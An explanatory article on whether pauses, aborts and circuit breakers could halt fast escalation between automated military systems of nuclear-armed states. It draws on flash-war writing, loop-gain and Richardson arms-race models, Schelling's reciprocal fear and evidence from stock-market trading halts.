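# Can fast automated feedback loops in nuclear-armed militaries be stopped by reset mechanisms?

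## What is a reset, and where would it sit in a nuclear-armed military?

Nuclear-armed states are automating many of the systems around their nuclear weapons, including air defences, drones, surveillance, and the software that sorts intelligence for commanders. When automated systems on opposing sides react to each other, each action can set off the next, and the exchange may grow faster than the people responsible for it can follow. A reset is any mechanism that halts such an exchange and returns it to a state where people can decide what to do. Nobody has yet seen a runaway exchange between the automated forces of two nuclear powers, so the evidence on whether a reset would work is indirect and comes from stock markets, weapons accidents, models and simulated crises.

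In a hypothetical case, two nuclear powers share a disputed border, and each has lined it with drones and air defences that can act without waiting for a person. In bad weather an eastern patrol drone drifts two kilometres across the border, and a western battery shoots it down. The eastern software treats the loss of a drone to a missile as an attack on the force, so it sends six drones at the radar that guided the shot. Because air raids often begin with attacks on radars, the western software classes the six drones as the start of a raid and attacks the sites they came from. Four minutes have passed, and neither government has made a decision. One of the radars under attack also gives warning of nuclear missiles, and an officer now has to judge whether its failure is part of a larger attack.

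A conventional conflict between nuclear powers is a realistic setting for an automated exchange, though nobody has observed such an exchange. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as a rare example of such a conflict. The fighting lasted several days and included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory.

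### Feedback loops and the "flash war"

The exchange on the invented border is a feedback loop, in which each side's action becomes the input to the other side's next action. Neither machine has to malfunction for this to happen. In April 2011 the Amazon price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23.6 million because two booksellers had left their pricing to software. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the competing copy's, and the other at 0.9983 times the first seller's. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each full round raised the price by about 27 per cent. At that rate a $100 book reaches $23 million in about 52 rounds. A loop grows if its gain, the average ratio of each response to the action that provoked it, is above 1, and dies out if the gain is below 1.

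Velez-Green (2015), then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the comparison between such spirals and war, using the fly book as one example. The essay, *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, appeared in Defense One in April 2015 as governments met in Geneva to debate autonomous weapons. It cited the book prices and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when interacting trading programs helped to drive American share prices down by nearly 10 per cent in minutes, and warned that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". The term has come to mean escalation driven by interacting automated systems too quickly for people to control.

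Velez-Green's example was in cyberspace. Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and counterattack, and A's defences do the same. As the attacks increase, they pass preset limits that extend the retaliation to new networks. Velez-Green proposed keeping a person in the decision process as a "human circuit breaker".

In a CNAS report the next year, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. He drew the market comparison in Foreign Policy (2018), observing that regulators can take a stock offline if its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have no such fail-safe. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), published an imagined history in which a flash war leads American and Chinese leaders to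 authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. As fiction, it is evidence only of what serving officers found plausible, but it illustrates how a loop can also run through people who act on machine outputs.

### What counts as a reset

The border exchange could be stopped by a pause, an abort or a stand-down. A pause holds back the next action and leaves everything else as it is. The western drones, for example, might stay on the ground for ten minutes while someone studies the radar picture. An abort cancels an action already under way, such as by ordering the six eastern drones to turn round. A stand-down moves whole forces to a lower state of readiness, with launchers unloaded and crews sent off alert. Any of these is a reset if it leaves people with a real choice at the end. A ten-minute pause is not a reset if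 the software then resumes before anyone has worked out what happened.

Every action also has a point of no return, after which nobody can recall or cancel it. For a drone that still has a radio link, that point may come seconds before impact. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that commanders can call nuclear bombers back but cannot disable an intercontinental ballistic missile after launch. A reset that works on the border may therefore be useless a few steps later in an escalation.

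Military writers describe the human role as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The "loop" here is one side's own cycle of sensing and acting, not the feedback loop between two sides. Scharre gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, and an American warship has a mode that, once the crew switches it on, detects incoming threats and shoots them down by itself. A sailor ready to switch it off is on the loop. If the missiles arrive too fast for the sailor to intervene, the sailor is in practice out of the loop.

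### How a nuclear order comes about

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and carry out the order. Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that American doctrine divides this into two parts. "NC2" is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. "NC3", which adds communications, is the equipment, facilities, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

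Hays describes the American sequence from warning to launch. Satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack. Officers assess the signs in a conference call and, if they find them credible, hold further conferences with the president and senior commanders. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps close by and picks from a set of prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before acting on it. Two people have to confirm and carry out critical steps, and no one knows enough to complete them alone.

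The difficulty is how little time a government would have to respond. Hays says it might have as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, and only minutes if the missiles were fired from submarines or from within the region. Missiles in fixed silos might not survive the attack, which gives a government a reason to launch them on sensor evidence before the attacking warheads arrive, an option called launch on warning. Scharre points out that the United States and Russia have both built forces that should be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, but a large strike could still badly weaken either country's forces, so the temptation to launch on warning remains. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would do so, wait for the first detonations or ride out the whole attack.

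The "always/never" requirement applies to all of this. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Specialists call the two halves positive and negative control. They conflict because a safeguard against accidental or unauthorised launch can also hinder an authorised one. A reset belongs to the "never" half. Each new way of stopping a nuclear strike could fail during a real attack, or an enemy could learn to trigger it. Scharre notes that an adversary who knows of weaknesses in the system may also take more risks. These dangers may be too great for the nuclear force, even though they are tolerable for a drone squadron.

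### Four places where automation sits

A nuclear-armed military could use automation in its warning sensors, in decision support, in conventional forces near nuclear ones, or in the launch order itself. Some of these are more exposed to a fast feedback loop than others.

Warning sensors have been partly automatic for most of their history. Hays traces the practice to the computers that processed American air defence radar data in the 1950s and to the satellites that, by the 1970s, could distinguish the heat of a missile plume from the background. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), today's systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically but still rely on human operators to interpret the results. Sensors don't fire weapons, so they cannot form a loop on their own, but they can spread a conventional fight to the nuclear system, as when the radar on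 the invented border stops working.

Decision support is software that sorts intelligence, ranks threats, drafts reports or proposes options. In one case in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders made plans to act on it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model. The story rests on four anonymous sources, and American forces came close to boarding the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). This was not a feedback loop, since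 no Chinese system was reacting, but it shows a machine's error passing through several people and leading to preparations for the use of force. A loop through decision support would run at the speed of staff work, in hours or perhaps minutes, and everyone in it would be relying on the machine's account of events.

A fast loop can run most easily through conventional forces. Drones, air defences and cyber defences both sense and act, the other side's systems watch for their actions, and a military can let them run without approving each step. They are dangerous here because they may share radars, satellites, bases or communications with nuclear forces, or may be able to hit nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that autonomous conventional weapons become destabilising when they put nuclear weapons or strategic command systems at greater risk, or merely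 seem to. The eastern drones on the border can therefore be destabilising even if they are not aimed at the western deterrent, as long as western officers cannot rule that out.

In the American system, people are involved at every critical step of a launch order, so a fast loop would have to act through them to reach nuclear use. It could do so by giving them false or alarming information and very little time. The natural place for an automatic reset is therefore among the conventional forces, where it can act before the exchange changes what the nuclear warning officers see. After that, stopping depends on the people in the conferences, and after launch it depends on whether the weapon can still be stopped.

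### Where AI stands in nuclear systems in late 2026

Public accounts differ in emphasis but agree that no government has announced that it is handing the launch decision to AI. Perry World House observes that governments have found this easy to disavow but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They report continuing work on AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but say that the department's main AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. The department used AI for intelligence and planning in the Iran campaign. Hays, writing in January, found that US Strategic Command had begun exploring how AI could speed up human decisions, and that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to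 put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as parts of the wider nuclear enterprise. It notes that many of these uses are already visible in Ukraine and Iran, which are conventional wars. Its title seems to contradict Scharre and Depp, but the two accounts can both be right because Scharre and Depp are describing the Pentagon's priorities for nuclear operations proper. Together, the accounts place most of today's AI in decision support and conventional forces, where a loop would do its early damage.

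More AI is planned for the warning sensors. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. If the software works, it should make false alarms less likely, and Hays adds that clearer warning data could give leaders more time to confer. So although AI in the warning system carries dangers, it might also slow a crisis down.

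Much remains unknown, and nearly all of the public detail is American. The Nuclear Threat Initiative holds that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks AI may create in the nuclear enterprise, and need to know more about where and how it is used. In a 2025 article, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter them indirectly through neighbouring systems. He also warned that leaders in a crisis may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the gravest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with authority over the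 weapons.

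## How could automated exchanges outrun their supervisors?

An automated exchange outruns its supervisors when it does serious damage in less time than they need to notice, understand and stop it. Whether this happens depends on the loop gain, the cycle time from an action to the response it provokes, and the delay between someone deciding to stop the exchange and the stop taking effect.

### From one action to the next

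Each cycle has four steps. On the invented border, western radar detects the six eastern drones. Software compares their number, speed and heading with stored patterns and labels them "start of a raid". A rule written months earlier ties that label to a response, in this case an attack on the launch sites. Eastern sensors then detect the attack, and the same steps begin on the other side.

The exchange can grow at the classification step, because designers who fear missing a real attack set the software to assume the worst about an ambiguous track. It can also grow at the response step, because a planner who wants to be sure of destroying a radar sends more drones than the job needs, as when the eastern side lost one drone and sent six.

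The slowest step in an exchange limits its speed. In the border exchange, detection and classification may take less than a second, but a drone has to fly to its target, so each cycle takes a minute or more. Two cyber defences trading attacks involve no flight time and might complete a cycle in a fraction of a second.

Neither side can calculate the gain beforehand, because it depends on both sides' software and rivals keep their code secret. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a military may not even know when its own weapons would fire first. He thinks experience might not help much, because each side keeps replacing its systems and lessons from one pair of systems may not apply to the next. A military also cannot simply make its weapons perfectly predictable, because a more adaptable enemy could exploit that.

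### Growth against delay

Suppose each response is m times as large as the action that provoked it. After n cycles, the intensity of the exchange, measured, for example, by the number of weapons fired or sites attacked, is mⁿ times its starting level. The numbers below are illustrative.

With a gain of 1.2 and a cycle of 2 seconds, intensity passes 100 times its starting level after 26 cycles, or 52 seconds. If someone orders a stop at the outset but it takes 60 seconds to work, it is too late, because intensity has already reached 237 times its starting level. A stop that takes 5 seconds halts the exchange at 1.4 times the starting level. If the cycle lasts 5 minutes, the same growth takes 130 minutes, and even the 60-second stop works before the first response.

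| Gain | Cycle time | Time to pass 100 times the start | Level when a 5-second stop works | Level when a 60-second stop works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 seconds | 52 seconds | 1.4 times | 237 times |
| 1.2 | 5 minutes | 130 minutes | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.05 | 2 seconds | 190 seconds | 1.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.9 | 2 seconds | never | 0.8 times | 0.04 times |

The exchange dies out on its own at a gain of 0.9. It still grows at 1.05, but slowly enough for the 60-second stop to be of some use. A stop is in time if its delay is shorter than the cycle time multiplied by ln M / ln m, where m is the gain and M is the largest tolerable growth. A military that cannot speed up its stop can therefore gain time by lengthening the cycle or lowering the gain.

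The table makes the stop look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that someone orders it at the first action. If nobody reacts until intensity has grown tenfold, which takes 26 seconds, the 5-second stop takes effect at about 15 times the starting level. Scharre counts the time between failure and correction among the main factors in what he calls a weapon's damage potential, along with the hazard of its task, its speed, its reach and its ammunition supply. Ammunition also limits how long the growth in the model can continue. A battery with sixteen missiles cannot increase its fire a hundredfold, so real exchanges level off, though perhaps only after they have done the damage that mattered.

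The two sides can have different gains. If the west answers each action with 1.6 times the force and the east with 0.9 times, a full round multiplies the intensity by 1.44, an average of 1.2 per response. The exchange grows even though the east responds with less force than it receives. If the east cut its own factor to 0.6, a round would multiply the intensity by 0.96 and the exchange would fade. One side can in principle end a loop alone, but it may have to absorb much more force than it returns.

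### Richardson's equations and what a reset leaves unchanged

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson studied the same kind of growth in arms races. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* set out his two equations, which in the most common notation are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two nations' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first nation arms in reaction to the second, and l measures the second's reaction to the first. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly the fatigue and expense of keeping up arms hold each nation back. The constants g and h represent grievances, which are positive when a nation is dissatisfied and negative when it is content.

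Arms levels stop changing where both rates are zero, at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). This balance is stable when ab is greater than kl, meaning that the two nations return to it after a disturbance. Suppose the second nation adds one unit of arms. The first will settle k/a units higher, and the second will answer that increase with l/b times as much. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the increase by a gain of kl/ab. The disturbance shrinks if this gain is below 1, but if kl exceeds ab, each trip adds more than the last.

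A reset changes x and y but leaves k, l, a, b, g and h as they were. If a nation and its rival have a = b = 1, k = l = 0.8 and g = h = 10, each settles at 50 units of arms. If both then disarm completely, each starts rearming at a rate of 10, and both climb back towards 50. Richardson observed that mutual disarmament "without satisfaction is not permanent". Lowering k and l to 0.5 would bring the balance down to 20. Raising them to 1.2 would remove any stable balance, so growth would resume after every reset and continue without limit. The same is true of the 2-second exchange. If a pause returns it to its starting level and the software then resumes with a gain of 1.2, it passes 100 times that level again 52 seconds later. A pause therefore only delays the escalation unless people use it to lower the gain.

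Growth does not require aggression either. If kl exceeds ab, two nations with no grievance can race once their arms pass a certain level, and Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness (k or l) for aggressive intent (g or h). Governments tire of paying for arms, but software does not tire, so automated forces may be worse placed than his nations in this respect. For them, a and b could be close to zero unless someone writes a restraint into the rules.

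Richardson's equations are better for reasoning about what a reset can do than for forecasting a particular conflict. Richardson tested them on the combined defence budgets of two opposing alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He fitted a line implying that the alliances would have been in balance at a total of about £195 million. Spending above that figure roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to £94 million, much as the model predicts. But the test rests on four data points, and Richardson assumed that both alliances had the same coefficients. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2016) compared an extended version with event data from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and judged it of limited use for modelling escalation.

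Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, show that with a time lag the balance fails, even when ab exceeds kl, if both nations act on information older than a certain threshold. In the symmetrical case this threshold is π/(2(a + k)), or about 0.87 time units for the nations above with k = 0.8. Beyond it, arms levels swing up and down by growing amounts. They infer that slow decisions aggravate an arms race. In the model, however, the lag delays restraint as well as reaction, because each nation cuts back according to what its own arsenal used to be, so the result does not show that a longer cycle is more dangerous in an automated exchange. Restraint that relies on old information can still come too late in such an exchange and then overshoot.

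### Mutual alarm

Richardson's coefficients describe how strongly each side reacts, but not why. One reason is fear of being struck first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents who both preferred peace could still drive each other to war. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

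Schelling's first model of this situation does not produce a spiral. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each also knows there is a probability P that the other will attack when it should not, through irrationality or accident. Attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − P) on average and holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P, so the two are equal when P is 0.5. If P is below 0.5 for both sides, they hold back, and their fears do not make an attack more likely. If P is above 0.5 for even one side, both attack at once, so the risk jumps at that threshold instead of building gradually.

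The spiral appears when fear changes the likelihood of an attack. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot by mistake, which makes the burglar nervous, which frightens the householder further. Schelling found that a warning system can have the same effect on a calm government. The system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly demand less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent sees the greater danger and does the same. Schelling concluded that this interaction could be "stable or explosive", depending on how sharply each side adjusts.

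This is another example of loop gain, this time involving evidence thresholds instead of drones. In an automated defence, the threshold may be a software setting that a commander can change along a whole front in minutes. States also start with different thresholds. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes Chinese officials as mainly worried about missing a real attack and American officials as mainly worried about a false alarm. If that is still true, the Chinese side would presumably be quicker to accept weak evidence in a crisis.

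Alarm can also reinforce itself within one government. Before and during the war scare of 1983, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer program called VRYAN that compared American and Soviet strength. It was supposed to identify when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. Horowitz and colleagues call this a feedback loop. It ran over months and years, so even a slow loop can mislead the people who rely on it.

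Schelling's model offers some support for a reset. Where both sides would rather attack than wait, he thought they could escape only through a binding agreement, and only if something delayed the next move long enough for them to reach one. A pause provides that delay, but agreement is harder to achieve, and halting can itself seem dangerous. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that the blog Isegoria reprinted in *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling described the mobilisation of 1914 as both hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Mobilisation then moved at the speed of railways, and governments had days to call it off.

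### Normal accidents

Militaries can lose control through accidents as well as through fear and fast responses. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads directly to the next with little time or slack in between.

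Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Within 13 seconds automatic safety systems had shut down the turbines, started emergency pumps, halted the nuclear chain reaction and opened a pressure relief valve. But someone had left a valve on the emergency line closed, and the relief valve stuck open. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

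The accident is awkward for anyone designing a reset because it continued after the most important stop had worked. The chain reaction ended within seconds, but the core kept producing heat and still needed water. The relief valve, itself a safety device, then let a third of that water escape. Similarly, a command that grounds every drone on the border could leave a radar blinded, missiles already in flight and an opponent who doesn't know the attack is over.

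Horowitz and colleagues note that automation tends to tighten the coupling, because each action can trigger the next at machine speed with no person in between. The problem is worse in war because two hostile militaries will probably see their systems interact for the first time in a real confrontation, whereas a power station's designers can at least test its parts together. Scharre adds that identical weapons share identical flaws. Thousands of copies of one program can therefore make the same mistake at the same moment, which is unlikely to happen with thousands of soldiers.

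Perrow's theory implies that a system will have an accident if it runs for long enough, but it doesn't predict how soon, so the accident could come next year or in two centuries. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have both become safer since the 1970s. Both improved partly because people learned from accidents, but nuclear-armed states cannot count on surviving enough flash wars to learn much from them.

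### Would a fast exchange matter for nuclear weapons?

One objection to the flash war idea is that an intercontinental missile takes up to half an hour to arrive, however fast either side's software is, so a government gains little by responding in two seconds rather than ten minutes. If the attack is small, the government has good reason to wait and limit the escalation. An attack large enough to disarm it would take so much preparation that its forces would probably be on alert already, and its main remaining option would be to retaliate. On this view, flash wars would be confined to areas where weapons act almost instantly and the speed of decisions sets the pace, such as cyberattacks, electronic jamming, lasers and other directed-energy weapons, and some short-range fighting.

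The objection is correct about missiles. In the model, a cycle cannot be shorter than the weapon's flight time, so computers could not trade nuclear strikes every few seconds. This limit is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear exchange needs just one cycle to become a disaster, while a drone exchange may need 26.

A second objection, made in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), is that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, which no leader would hand to a machine. Elected leaders would not let software choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone a nuclear target. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Militaries also don't have much use for machine speed in nuclear targeting. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped each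 side find and strike moving targets, in a cycle that one military analysis called a "90-second war" repeated over months, but nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance.

That argument is persuasive about delegation, but a fast exchange can change what political leaders see and how long they have to think, even if the decision stays with them. Suppose one state's automated cyber defences pursue an intruder into an opponent's network that also carries missile-warning data, and part of the warning system fails. The opponent's officers may take this for the opening of a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues would class the intrusion as inadvertent escalation, in which a state means to act but does not know that it is crossing its opponent's red line. They reserve "accidental escalation" for acts that a state did not intend at all, such as a launch caused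 by a malfunction.

Leaders would also have less time to decide. If a government has 15 minutes of warning and its officers need 10 of them to establish that stray drones destroyed the missing radar, its leaders have 5 left for the decision. (These figures are also illustrative.) AI Frontiers warns of shorter decision times too, but for a different reason. It expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which can fly round sensors, to cut the time for a decision to less than 10 minutes. It adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first idea anyone proposes. The weapons' flight path would shorten the decision time even without a feedback loop, but an automated exchange would use up part of the time that remained.

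Political control is also less reliable in a crisis than the second objection assumes. Schelling called even a cool-headed government an "imperfect decision system", because much depends on who happens to be in the room, which studies they have finished and what they have delegated to others. He thought a state could enter a situation fully expecting to get out of it and still fail to do so.

The reply to both objections is an inference, and each step in it could fail. The conventional and nuclear forces would have to share something that the fast exchange can damage, or the exchange would have to look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Officers would then have to misread what had happened, and leaders would have to act before anyone corrected the mistake. A state that kept its warning sensors and networks separate from its conventional ones would prevent the first step, even if the exchange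 on the border never slowed down.

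## What have trading halts shown?

Most of the direct evidence on whether a reset can work comes from financial exchanges, which have interrupted runaway automated trading many times. They usually use circuit breakers, which are resets that trigger automatically when a measured quantity, normally a price, crosses a set threshold. Some halts have worked well, but at least one scheme probably made matters worse.

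### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with traders already nervous about economic news from Europe, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length the account by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fund's program started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time and aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled.

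That rule made a feedback loop possible. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment, bought many of the first contracts. They absorbed the selling for about nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Their sales raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. With few outside buyers left, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High volume usually means a market can absorb a large order, but here much of it came from the same contracts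 changing hands repeatedly.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or roughly 0.6 per cent, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopens with an auction. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall.

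### Why five seconds could be enough

At the pace of the preceding 14 seconds, nearly 20,000 more contracts would have traded during the five-second pause, in a market with orders to buy barely 1,000. The pause gave buyers time to place orders, and the auction then matched those orders with the sellers' all at once, at a single price. CME Group, which owns the exchange, gave much the same explanation, though it had an interest in praising its own safeguard.

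The fund kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest while the market was rising, so the pause did not remove the original selling pressure. Buyers returned, however. Low prices attract buyers, so a falling market usually has people outside the loop who can profit by stopping it. A military crisis may have no one in that position. Prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned without the pause, and a single event cannot rule that out, but the market turned so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely.

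The pause also covered only the E-mini market, and many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. For some orders, the only prices available were "stub quotes", placeholders that could be as low as a penny.

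The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. A trade can be reversed, unlike a missile strike, because both sides can hand back the money and entitlements they exchanged. But a trader who had bought at a distorted price and resold after the recovery could end up owing shares once the purchase was cancelled. CME Group asked regulators for uniform cancellation rules, fixed in advance. Without them, buyers cannot be sure which trades will stand, so they may stay out of a falling market when their purchases are needed.

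### The dispute over causes

The regulators' account put the fund's order at the centre of the crash. CME Group objected, pointing out that the fund made less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline and that its order was a legitimate hedge. Chilton (2010), one of the futures regulator's own commissioners, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

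Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, using records that identified each account. High-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the calmer days. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The crash therefore did not require the fast programs to malfunction or behave unusually.

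Other explanations are still possible. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen suggesting that the trading link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. They also cite Easley and co-authors, who found abnormal order flow hours before the crash. Stop Logic responded to a symptom, the chain of stop orders in a market with few buyers, so it would have tripped no matter who had caused the shortage.

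### How halts work now

American regulators introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. They added halts for single stocks after 2010. The current version of the single-stock rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes.

| Halt | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | 15 minutes |
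| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| Single stock | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds; the band is typically 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others | Usually 5 minutes |
| CME futures | A very fast price move | A few seconds |

The first two levels of the market-wide circuit breaker halt trading only if they are reached before 3:25 p.m. The current CME safeguard covers more contracts than the 2010 one. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, when the leading contract in a group such as equities triggers it, order matching stops across the whole group and in the related options.

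*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the first time the market-wide breaker tripped, on 27 October 1997. The Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, prices fell rapidly and within 24 minutes reached the second threshold, at 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The market stabilised the next day, and regulators later replaced the point thresholds with much wider percentage ones.

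Single-stock halts had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when more than 1,000 were triggered, many in exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 never fell by the 7 per cent that would have halted the whole market, so the market stayed open while hundreds of individual stocks and funds stopped and restarted at different times. An exchange-traded fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They could not do that reliably when either might be halted, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Each halt followed its rule correctly, but together the halts made it harder for traders to work out what stocks and funds were worth.

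In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days, each time after a 7 per cent fall. Hui Chen, the finance professor who led the work on circuit breakers, said in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold. Investors were reacting to very bad news, and Chen thought the market would probably have managed without the halts.

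### China and the magnet effect

China adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after a severe fall in share prices in 2015. A 5 per cent drop in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent drop would close the market for the day. The scheme began on 4 January 2016. That afternoon the index fell 5 per cent, and it reached the 7 per cent threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The authorities suspended the scheme that day, its fourth in operation.

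Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen without panic or misinformation. The basic model, described in the earlier draft, has two investors, one more optimistic than the other about a stock's future dividend. While the market is open, the price is an average of their valuations, weighted by wealth. The optimist borrows to buy more stock, which is reasonable as long as he can sell some if bad news arrives.

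A halt takes away that option. Once trading stops, an optimist with borrowed money could lose everything before he can sell, so he must pay off his debt before the market closes. The pessimist has to take the shares, and the price at closure falls to the pessimist's valuation, however little of the wealth he owns. The halt therefore distorts the price more when the optimist has more of the wealth. For illustration, suppose the optimist values the stock at $100 and the pessimist at $90. If the pessimist has half the wealth, the open-market price is about $95 and the halt lowers it by $5. If he has a tenth, the price is about $99 and the halt lowers it by $9.

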